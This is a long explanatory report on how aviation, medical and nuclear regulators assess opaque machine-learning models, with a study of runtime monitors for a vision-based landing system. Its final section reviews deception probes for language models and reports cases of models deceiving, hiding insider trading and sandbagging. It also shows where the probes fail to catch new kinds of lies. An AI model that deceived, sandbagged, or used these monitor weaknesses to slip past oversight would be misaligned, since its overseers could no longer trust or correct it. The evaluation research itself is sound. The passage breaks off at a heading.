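| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Released on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; still a proposal |
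| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026; not on EASA's September list of recent work |
| FAA roadmap | First version published in July 2024; formal guidance to follow |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Last reported as under development, with publication planned for June 2026 |

EASA's first proposal, which was open for public consultation for three months, would turn its ideas about trustworthy AI into detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The group that helped write it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* by Halldale, an aviation training publisher. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* name the second issue of the Concept Paper as the basis for the work, so the paper's approach to explainability is likely to carry over into the rules.

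The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other system. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this requirement goes further than EASA's guidance, because developers would have to explain a network's processing and not just manage the risk of leaving it unexplained. That could exclude most large networks for now. The association may mean something weaker, since it also asks for systems that are open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure, which good records could partly provide.

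The second proposal matters more for anyone who wants to certify an aircraft. EASA told Halldale that it would link the first proposal's general requirements to existing aviation regulations. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA may amend, from airworthiness and flight operations to drones and ground handling. In November 2025, AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and the new draft of the Concept Paper among its recent work, but not the second proposal.

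In its 2024 roadmap, the US FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on AI by the end of that year, and to issue position papers on particular uses of machine learning in early 2026. It set no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which it usually describes accepted ways to comply. These are planned dates, and the papers may not have appeared on time. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, reviews verification methods for airborne AI and finds that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

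Both agencies are relying on an industry standard to supply much of the missing detail. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA expects industry standards to help define the parameters of an ODD and refine the data requirements. The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 (EUROCAE, 2026) still lists the standard as under development. If regulators accept the finished version, it could play a similar role for machine learning to the one DO-178C plays for ordinary software.

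### Online learning and language models

EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval. EASA told Halldale that its first proposal would also prohibit learning during operation in certified environments. A developer may collect data in service and train a new version offline, but must introduce it through a controlled process. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. It wants safety assurance for every new version of a learned system and considers systems that keep learning in service a matter for research. If a network changed during a flight, the network in use would no longer be the one engineers had tested.

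Language models are outside the second issue of the Concept Paper for a different reason. They are in EASA's long-term plan, but the issue covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and which developers commonly use in the later stages of training a chatbot. The proposed third issue extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) says it also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, but its announcement does not mention language models. In September 2026, EASA still listed language models among emerging technologies for discussion.

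Extending the guidance to language models would require substantial changes. Engineers can set a range of brightness for a camera and check that the test pictures cover it. It is much less clear which ranges to set for a prompt, which may be in any language, on any subject, and from someone trying to make the model misbehave. Without a well-defined operational design domain (ODD), an assessor could not judge whether the test data were representative, and a generalisation bound would apply to an unknown share of real use.

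## How do medical-device and nuclear regulators treat opaque models?

Medical regulators let clinics use neural networks that nobody can fully explain, as long as a study shows how well the device does its stated job. Nuclear regulators have less experience with AI and have so far published general principles for it. Their older rules on computers still apply.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by the start of 2025. Most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device does not have to contain AI. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

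The most detailed recommendations are in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that does not bind manufacturers. Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the agency has made finishing the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

A manufacturer first states what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it, then tests the device for that intended use. The FDA wants the manufacturer to fix the study protocol, success criteria and statistical analysis before the study begins, and to hide the test data from the model's developers. In a diagnostic study, the experts who decide the correct diagnosis should not see the device's answer. Every performance estimate needs a confidence interval.

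If a device only advises a doctor, its accuracy on its own may not matter much. The manufacturer may need a reader study, which compares how well doctors perform with and without the device.

The FDA also wants separate results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or images from different scanners. A model may have learned that patients from one hospital tend to be ill, and an average over all hospitals could hide this. The FDA says such mistakes are especially hard to find in complex models, whose variables people may not understand. It recommends better and more varied test data. But subgroups are often small, and the FDA does not expect a statistically conclusive result for each one unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. If a device finds the disease in all 20 affected patients from one subgroup, its miss rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

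Manufacturers have to describe the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. A reviewer therefore learns how the developers designed and trained the model, but not necessarily why it flags a particular patient.

Users get a simpler account on the label, which should include the fact that the device uses AI, the data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known weaknesses. However, the FDA warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

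### An eye-screening device

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. It was the first device that could make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

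*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 people, of whom 819 had complete results. The device found 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of about 87%. It correctly passed 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 90%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the trial's goal of 85%.

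The device missed about one case in eight. That rate is slightly too high for SIL 1 and more than 1,000 times ONR's limit for a computer-based safety system. If a clinic screened one patient an hour and one in ten had the disease, the device would miss a case about every 80 hours, while aviation allows each catastrophic failure condition once in a billion flight hours.

A missed case of retinopathy is much less serious than a plane crash, though. The disease usually develops slowly, and the patient should have another test a year later. If the two results were independent, the device would miss the same patient twice about 1.6% of the time. They probably aren't, since software that misses the disease in an eye once may miss it there again, but the disease may also become easier to see as it gets worse.

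The main reason to accept the error rate is that many patients would otherwise get no test. FDA officials said in 2018 that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Among 500 people who have the eye disease and would not have seen a specialist, the device would find about 437 cases if everyone had usable photographs. The other 63 would have gone undiagnosed anyway, although some may now feel reassured and ignore symptoms. The argument is weaker where the device replaces an eye specialist, because its miss rate should then be compared with the specialist's.

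The FDA also restricted which patients clinics could test with IDx-DR. The device was for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and clinics were not to use it on patients who were pregnant or had had certain eye treatments. These restrictions serve much the same purpose as an operational design domain in aviation.

IDx-DR is only partly a black box. It has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Someone could use this structure to investigate a mistake. But a regulator can't work out from the detectors' familiar names how many patients the device will miss, so the FDA needed the trial.

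### After a device goes on sale

A trial tests one version of a model. A manufacturer that wants to improve the model later can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

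A plan for an eye-screening device might cover support for a second camera. It could require the new version to reach 85% sensitivity on a fresh set of photographs from that camera, with no loss of accuracy on the old one. The plan saves a regulatory step, but the manufacturer would still have to collect those photographs, because the plan does not make evidence about the old version apply to the new one.

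A model's performance can also change without any change to the model, for example if patients get older on average or a hospital replaces its scanners. The FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not fully control these risks, and wants manufacturers to monitor shifts in inputs, patients and user behaviour. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application unless the rules for that type of device require one. Manufacturers still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual rise in missed diagnoses could easily go undetected in a system that relies on such reports.

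### Generative AI as a trainee doctor

These methods assume that a device has a limited task. A chatbot that answers medical questions may receive almost any input and give different answers to the same input. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency does not present its contents as proposed policy.

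The FDA (2026) compares the evaluation it has in mind to the training and assessment of physicians. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a legal commentary, describes two stages of this evaluation. The first, benchmarking, covers clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and the ability to generalise. The second is clinical confirmation under realistic conditions, which could mean running the device on old patient records or letting it work in the background without affecting care. Some devices would need a full prospective study.

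The comparison with doctors has two weaknesses. Examiners can test a doctor on a sample of cases because they have a good idea of what else a person who passes will know, but a model may answer a hard question correctly and then fail an easy one. A model's mistakes also affect patients in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

Mondaq adds that many of these devices use another company's foundation model, and that the device maker may know little about the model's training data or architecture. A device maker in that position would struggle to provide white-box evidence even if the FDA asked for it.

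### Do explanations help?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual decisions. One of their main targets is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. When a model classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia, the heat map might highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there affected the result. A doctor may assume it was a patch of infection when it was something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues think thorough validation, including tests on data from other hospitals, is a better basis for trust. They still see a use for explanations when developers look for faults or auditors examine a system.

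*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that helps decide when to take patients off a ventilator. It shows where explanations could support particular claims in the model's safety case, the argument that it is safe to use. One such claim might be that the model relies on clinically relevant measurements, which correct answers alone could not establish. The paper also concludes that explanations are not enough by themselves to assure safety.

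The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ward distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision and mostly serve users, from global ones, which cover the model's overall logic and mostly serve developers. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticize local explanations given to doctors and patients, while Jia and colleagues defend explanations as evidence for people who build and assess systems, so the two arguments are compatible. How much an assessor should trust an explanation whose error rate nobody has measured remains in dispute.

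A randomised experiment has since tested whether explanations keep doctors from being misled by a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
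|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval extends to a gain of seven points, so they may have helped somewhat. But they clearly did not enable most clinicians to recognise a systematically wrong model, which is when an explanation would matter most. The result applies to heat maps in an online survey, and a developer with a week to study the same model might have found the bias.

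*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports similar views from interviews with 15 experts in explainable AI and certification. The experts considered explanations useful for checking whether a model is plausible and for finding bias and errors, but saw little potential for assuring safety. Certification needs complete and correct information, and current methods do not reliably provide it. Many developers chose a method called SHAP because it was free and easy to use, even though the interviewees knew of doubts about its reliability. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks in German-speaking countries, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how common each view is.

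Fresz and colleagues also mention ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that gives explanations a more formal role. It recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts. Developers can turn that analysis into a pass-or-fail test, which is close to what Jia and colleagues propose.

The FDA accepts that explanation tools can increase transparency, but warns that poorly designed ones could "significantly mislead users". It wants manufacturers to test explanation tools as they would other parts of the device.

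Explanations matter more in the FDA's rules on clinical decision support software. Such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA still focuses on whether a health professional can understand the basis of a recommendation. IDx-DR could not use this exemption because it analyses medical images.

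According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and removed its discussion of automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine) and of urgent decisions, which leave little time to check anything. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests this was a mistake. Clinicians who received an explanation still followed a biased model, so showing doctors the basis of a recommendation is a poor substitute for testing the software.

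### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI, which the UK's ONR called the first of its kind (*New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*, 2024). The paper sets out principles, but the regulators state that it represents neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Any later rules will go through each agency's usual process.

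Nuclear Engineering International reports that the nuclear regulators suggest managing an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts. The FDA's discussion paper sorts generative devices by nearly the same two factors, and EASA also considers both authority and criticality. A program that searches maintenance records for an engineer would rank low on both consequence and autonomy, and one that moved control rods by itself would rank high on both.

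The paper also covers human factors, the management of AI from design to deployment, and the use of existing safety and security engineering principles. A briefing by WINS (2024), a nuclear security organisation, lists the use of existing principles first. According to NucNet, the regulators also want "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. The medical experiment shows that this balance may be hard to achieve.

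They also see benefits. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes them as saying that operators could retrain AI dynamically to learn from new experience. Such retraining would be hard to reconcile with a reliability claim based on tests of an earlier version, and these principles contain nothing as specific as the FDA's change control plans.

Applications may soon test the principles. Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023) reports that the US regulator expected licence applications involving AI within a few years. The firmest position on safety functions since the joint paper is the 2026 common position of ONR and ten other bodies, which also covers machine learning.

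ONR's limits on reliability claims give operators little reason to install a neural network in a protection system. Suppose a network with ONR's default claim of three failures in ten demands guarded against the same fault as an independent, hard-wired system that fails once in 1,000. Both would fail together on three demands in 10,000, so the network would make the plant only about three times safer against that fault.

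A network could do more good in the ordinary control system, with conventional protection behind it. If it made one mistake a year that required a shutdown, and the plant had the computer and hard-wired backup from the earlier reactor example, the plant would go unprotected once in ten million years. Engineers would not need to know why the network made its mistakes, and they could measure how often it made them, because once a year is frequent enough to observe. They would still have to show that the protection systems are independent of the network and can cope with any state it might put the reactor in.

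This arrangement works because shutting the plant down makes it safe, and simple measurements show when to do so. Eye screening has no equivalent safeguard because a hard-wired circuit cannot recognise retinopathy. The FDA therefore relies on trials, which can measure a miss rate of one in eight with a few hundred patients. Aviation regulators cannot check their limit with trials, so for now they restrict how the models are used.

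## What happened when interpretability was tried on an aircraft landing system?

Aviation cannot measure its failure rates with trials, so strong enough evidence from inside a network would be valuable. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They separated a network's internal features into those that describe the runway and those that describe the image's appearance, measured how much the network relies on each kind, and built a monitor from the result. They offer it as evidence for EASA's objectives on a system's "situation representation", its internal picture of the scene.

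### Finding the runway corners

The network estimates where the four corners of the runway are in a picture of an approach. Engineers know the real coordinates of the corners, so they can calculate the aircraft's position from these estimates by ordinary geometry. Small errors matter because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin and colleagues say an error of more than two pixels may shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the line of approach.

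The network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and produces a list of 384 numbers, h, for each patch. A small final layer, called the head, gives patch p a weight for corner k:

α_pk = exp(w_k·h_p) ÷ Σ_q exp(w_k·h_q)

Here w_k is a list of learned weights, and the sum runs over all patches. The estimated corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by α. The head has only about 1,500 learned weights, so most of the runway recognition must happen before it. This makes the lists h a sensible place to look for it.

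The pictures come from a public dataset that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe in *LARD 2.0*. It uses different airports for training and testing. On the test pictures, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues consider the median typically acceptable and attribute the higher mean to pictures where the runway is heavily obscured or partly out of frame. But half the pictures had an error above 1.9 pixels, so a large share probably had an error above two.

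### Sorting features into content and style

Valentin and colleagues split the lists into features using K-SVD, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. It also approximates each list as a sum of dictionary entries, h ≈ Dz, but it sets a fixed limit on how many entries can be active, here eight of 512.

They then compared four sources of pictures: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite images from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. All four show runways from the air, but they look different. For each entry j and source s, let p_j^s be the share of patches on which the entry is active. The measure of how much this share varies is

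CV_j = (standard deviation of p_j^s across sources) ÷ (mean of p_j^s across sources)

For example, an entry active on 3%, 4%, 5% and 4% of patches has a CV of about 0.18. An entry active on 16% of X-Plane patches and never elsewhere has the same mean but a CV of about 1.7. Entries below the median CV count as content, and the rest count as style.

The example pictures fit these labels. The displayed content entries respond to runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style entries to textures and rendering artefacts. However, Valentin and colleagues show only four of each and describe the selection as slightly curated.

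The labels measure stability across four sources, which is not quite the same as relevance to landing. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that an entry that responded to clear skies would be labelled as content if every source had clear skies. This could have happened, because Bougacha and colleagues restricted the dataset to good weather. They also found that runway detectors trained on ArcGIS pictures worked reasonably well on Bing Maps pictures and vice versa, so the four sources may be less varied than they seem. Conversely, an entry for a runway marking could be labelled as style if X-Plane draws that marking unusually.

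Splitting at the median also always labels half the entries as content. A network that had learned almost nothing except textures would still have 256 of its 512 entries labelled as content. The split therefore cannot show that a network has learned the right features, and the argument depends on how much the head uses the content entries.

### How much the network relies on content

The reliance score for an entry is

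score_j = ‖W d_j‖ × E[|z_j|]

where d_j is the entry, W contains the head's weights for all four corners, and E[|z_j|] is the entry's average strength over all patches, counting zero where it is inactive. An entry scores highly if the head is sensitive to it and it is often or strongly active. Adding up the scores gives the share that belongs to content.

Valentin and colleagues calculated this for a network pretrained on general-purpose images and for one trained from scratch on runway images, and averaged the results over five training runs.

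| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Median test error | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean test error | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Reliance on content | 82% | 80% |

The abstract's claim that the head places "almost all" of its weight on content is too strong for a result of 82%. Nearly a fifth of the reliance is on entries that the paper itself classifies as style.

It is also unclear what baseline the 82% should be compared with. Half the entries are content, but entries that are active in more places score higher, so the baseline may not be 50%. Suppose the four sources are the same size, every content entry is active on 2% of patches in all four, and every style entry is active on 2% of patches in only one. Content would then get 80% of the reliance even if the head were equally sensitive to every entry. Real style entries are probably less confined to one source, which would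 make the effect smaller. The study does not repeat the calculation with random head weights, which would show how much of the 82% comes from training.

The score can even count entries that have no effect. The head compares patches with one another, so an entry that is equally active on every patch raises all the exponents for a corner by the same amount and cancels out of α. Haze over the whole picture might produce such an entry. To find out which entries the head uses, researchers would have to remove entries and see whether the corners move, which Valentin and colleagues leave to future work.

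The comparison between the two networks is the study's most direct test of the score, and the result is not encouraging. The network trained from scratch makes much larger errors but relies on content to almost the same degree. Valentin and colleagues accept that the score cannot explain the gap in errors, but they suggest that reliance on content may explain why both networks do fairly well. To support this, they would need a bad network with a low score. They could try training a network on X-Plane pictures alone, because Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained this way did well on X-Plane and poorly on everything else. If the new network's reliance on content were still around 80%, the score would be of little use for finding shortcuts.

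Another weakness is that Valentin and colleagues fitted the dictionary on the same test pictures they used to calculate the scores. They did not use the correct corner positions in the fit, so this is less serious than training the network on its test pictures. But the dictionary might describe pictures from new airports less well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a safer procedure for a network that analyses pictures of aircraft, in which the researchers fitted the dictionary on training pictures only.

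### A check that runs during landing

The monitor uses the same dictionary to decide whether to trust each estimate. It averages the patches using the head's own weights, finds which entries are active in the result, and calculates

P(usable) = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

where a_j is 1 if entry j is active and 0 otherwise. Valentin and colleagues require b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. An active entry can therefore only raise confidence in the picture, and a picture with no active entries gets a probability of at most one half. A penalty on the size of the β_j sets most of them to zero.

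The highlighted version of the monitor used 34 of the 512 entries, 78% of them content, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. Having so few entries makes it unusually easy to inspect. An engineer could look at all 34 and ask why a landing monitor needs the seven or so that count as style. The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a penalty that allows few entries favours ones that work in all four sources.

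The test may have been easy. The positive cases were crops that contained the runway, and the negative cases were crops from the same pictures with all four of the runway's corners outside the frame. Many of the negative crops probably show only fields or sky. Some may be harder, because about 64% of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways and a crop could show part of the neighbouring one. Valentin and colleagues do not report separate results for crops that show a neighbouring runway.

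A landing system also has to recognise pictures that do contain the runway but lead the network to a wrong answer, such as the heavily hidden runways that caused the high mean error. The study does not test whether the monitor flags them. Valentin and colleagues call their idea "out-of-model-scope" detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) had already used that name for detecting inputs on which a model is wrong. It showed that a monitor can be very good at spotting unfamiliar pictures and still give a false impression of safety, because models also make mistakes on familiar ones.

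### From AUROC to a miss rate

An operator needs to know how many unusable crops the monitor will miss at a particular threshold. The study does not report this number, and we cannot calculate it from the AUROC of 0.96 alone. We can estimate it if we assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Without that assumption, the same AUROC is compatible with a very wide range of miss rates.

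| Usable crops wrongly rejected | Unusable crops missed, assuming bell curves | Unusable crops missed, possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0% to 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% to 80% |
| 1% | 44% | 3% to 100% |

Even a precise miss rate would not give a failure rate per flight hour, which also depends on how often unusable crops occur. Durand and colleagues give an example set of requirements in which a landing system may report a wrong latitude once in ten million approaches. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of unusable crops, and every miss leads to a wrong latitude. The system would meet the limit only if unusable crops occurred on no more than one approach in two million. With the same AUROC, it would exceed the limit by a factor of 2,000 if they occurred on one approach in 1,000.

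Engineers could estimate that frequency from flight records. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes how to do this for a runway detector, using a model of how likely each approach angle and distance is. But the artificial crops in the landing study do not correspond to any known event in flight. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes the general point that developers can measure how often such a monitor raises false alarms, but they have no representative sample of everything it should catch.

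Whether an error by the network is dangerous also depends on the rest of the aircraft. A landing system would normally combine the camera's estimate with data from other sensors, so one bad image may do no harm. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway, and found situations where the network's error was large but the aircraft stayed safe.

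*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a check on TaxiNet's neuron values, which the researchers included in a mathematical model of the whole steering system. They could then calculate the probability that the aircraft would stop because the check had failed several times in a row. That probability is much closer to what a safety assessment needs than an AUROC is, but the calculation became far slower when they included statistical confidence.

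### Monitors tested on real mistakes

A French group tested a similar kind of monitor against a runway detector's actual errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used 2,212 artificial pictures from an earlier version of the landing dataset. By the paper's fairly strict standard, the detector was wrong on about 20% of them.

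The study compared three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. The second checked simple properties of the image, such as brightness. The third, an internal monitor, recorded the range of values that the network's last layer before the output took when the detector was right, and rejected anything outside that range.

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected |
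|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct results. The first two monitors did little better, though their main purpose is to detect unsuitable conditions rather than errors. The internal monitor did clearly better, which is a point in favour of white-box methods. But it still missed four errors out of five, far more than the three failures in ten of ONR's default claim. It also performed badly on damaged pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong 82% of the time, and the internal monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. The monitor of picture properties caught them all, but only because it rejected every picture.

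Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results for safety-critical systems. Their figures are not directly comparable with the Stanford AUROC, because the networks and the tests differ, but they suggest that catching a detector's real mistakes is much harder than noticing that a runway is missing.

A monitor can also work without access to the network's internals. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. The system calculates the aircraft position that best fits the network's estimates of the four runway corners, then calculates where the corners should appear when seen from that position. If the two sets of corners differ by more than the network's predicted uncertainty allows, the system rejects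 the result. When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones.

This check fails if all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, because some position will then fit them perfectly. This could happen if the network located the wrong runway. The internal monitor might not catch the error, because it detects runway features and the wrong runway has them too.

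### What is missing before certification

Valentin and colleagues do not claim that their evidence is ready for certification. They want a formal specification of which dictionary entries should count as content for a given task. This would help with the problem of the median, because engineers could decide in advance that threshold markings are relevant and then check whether the network represents them. They also want an analysis of how completely the dictionary covers what the network represents. The dictionary explains just over 90% of the variation in a sample of patches that favours those the head uses most, and a dangerous feature could be in the remainder.

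They would also like to know whether the results are stable when they retrain the network. The totals were fairly similar across five runs, but that does not show that the same entries appeared each time. An engineer who had approved 34 entries would have to start again if retraining produced a different set. K-SVD may have an advantage, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that classical dictionary methods often recover the same dictionary across runs.

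So far, the researchers have tested one task and one type of network, and they plan to combine the internal monitor with checks on the output. They would also need pictures taken by real cameras in worse weather. Every picture in LARD 2.0 comes from a simulator or a virtual globe, and the dataset has no landings in fog, in rain or at night, the conditions in which a pilot would probably want the most help.

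## How accurate are interpretability methods on large language models?

The landing network had one task, and its engineers knew where the runway corners were. Language models do many tasks, and the properties that worry people most, such as deception and hidden objectives, are hard to define and even harder to label. Researchers have still measured how well several methods detect these properties. The best results are very good, but they often do not hold for kinds of deception absent from the method's training data.

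### Probes that detect deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known result in 2025, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model each factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this method leaves out the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of each statement. The training data might include activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe has to rely on the model's intention.

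The researchers tested the probe on more realistic scenarios, such as a model that hides insider trading from its boss. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

A miss rate of 1% to 5% would put the probe in the SIL 1 range if the test scenarios were representative of deception in real use. To support the best claim that ONR accepts, one miss in 10,000, the probe would have to catch about 30,000 real cases in a row, which is more than anyone has collected.

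The false alarms are a more immediate problem. If a company runs the probe on a million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time employees. If only one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. The probe could still be useful as a first filter, because a slower, more accurate check would then have to examine only about 1% of the conversations.

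The false-positive rate also depends on what people use the model for. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. A service with many novelist users should expect more than 10,000 alarms.

### New kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same type of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance. The probe usually scored honest responses there as more deceptive than lies.

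The activations did contain the necessary information. When the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. But a probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect another. Natarajan and colleagues tried 57 other pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the best single probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what selecting among these probes could achieve.

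They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they fear and choose a probe to match. This is sensible for a known threat, such as a model that exaggerates its sales figures. It helps less with a claim that deception is absent, which has to cover kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found an even larger drop. It tested six types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, using four datasets of lies that differed from the training data. Each type's average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.48. A probe trained within each dataset averaged 0.93, but it had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

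The averages combine very different results. In one dataset, the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, and an ordinary logistic-regression probe caught 91% to 99% of those lies. In another, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, and the same type of probe caught at most 1% of those lies. A developer who tested the probe only on the first dataset would have had good reason to trust it.

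Some of these failures may be fixable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes the fragility of probes to narrow training data. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, probes trained on responses in varied styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. However, new kinds of lies are probably harder to detect than familiar kinds told in a new style.

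*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to keep only the activation directions that seem to transfer, using Llama 3.1 8B and a probe trained on role-played deception. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for detecting false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

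The sandbagging results suggest that the original figures may not hold for other models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on this task with Llama 3.3 70B, while Natarajan and colleagues' version of it scored 0.518 with Gemma 2 9B. The smaller model may represent deception less clearly, but its responses also differed from the larger model's, so it is unclear which difference lowered the score.

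### A high AUROC and a low catch rate

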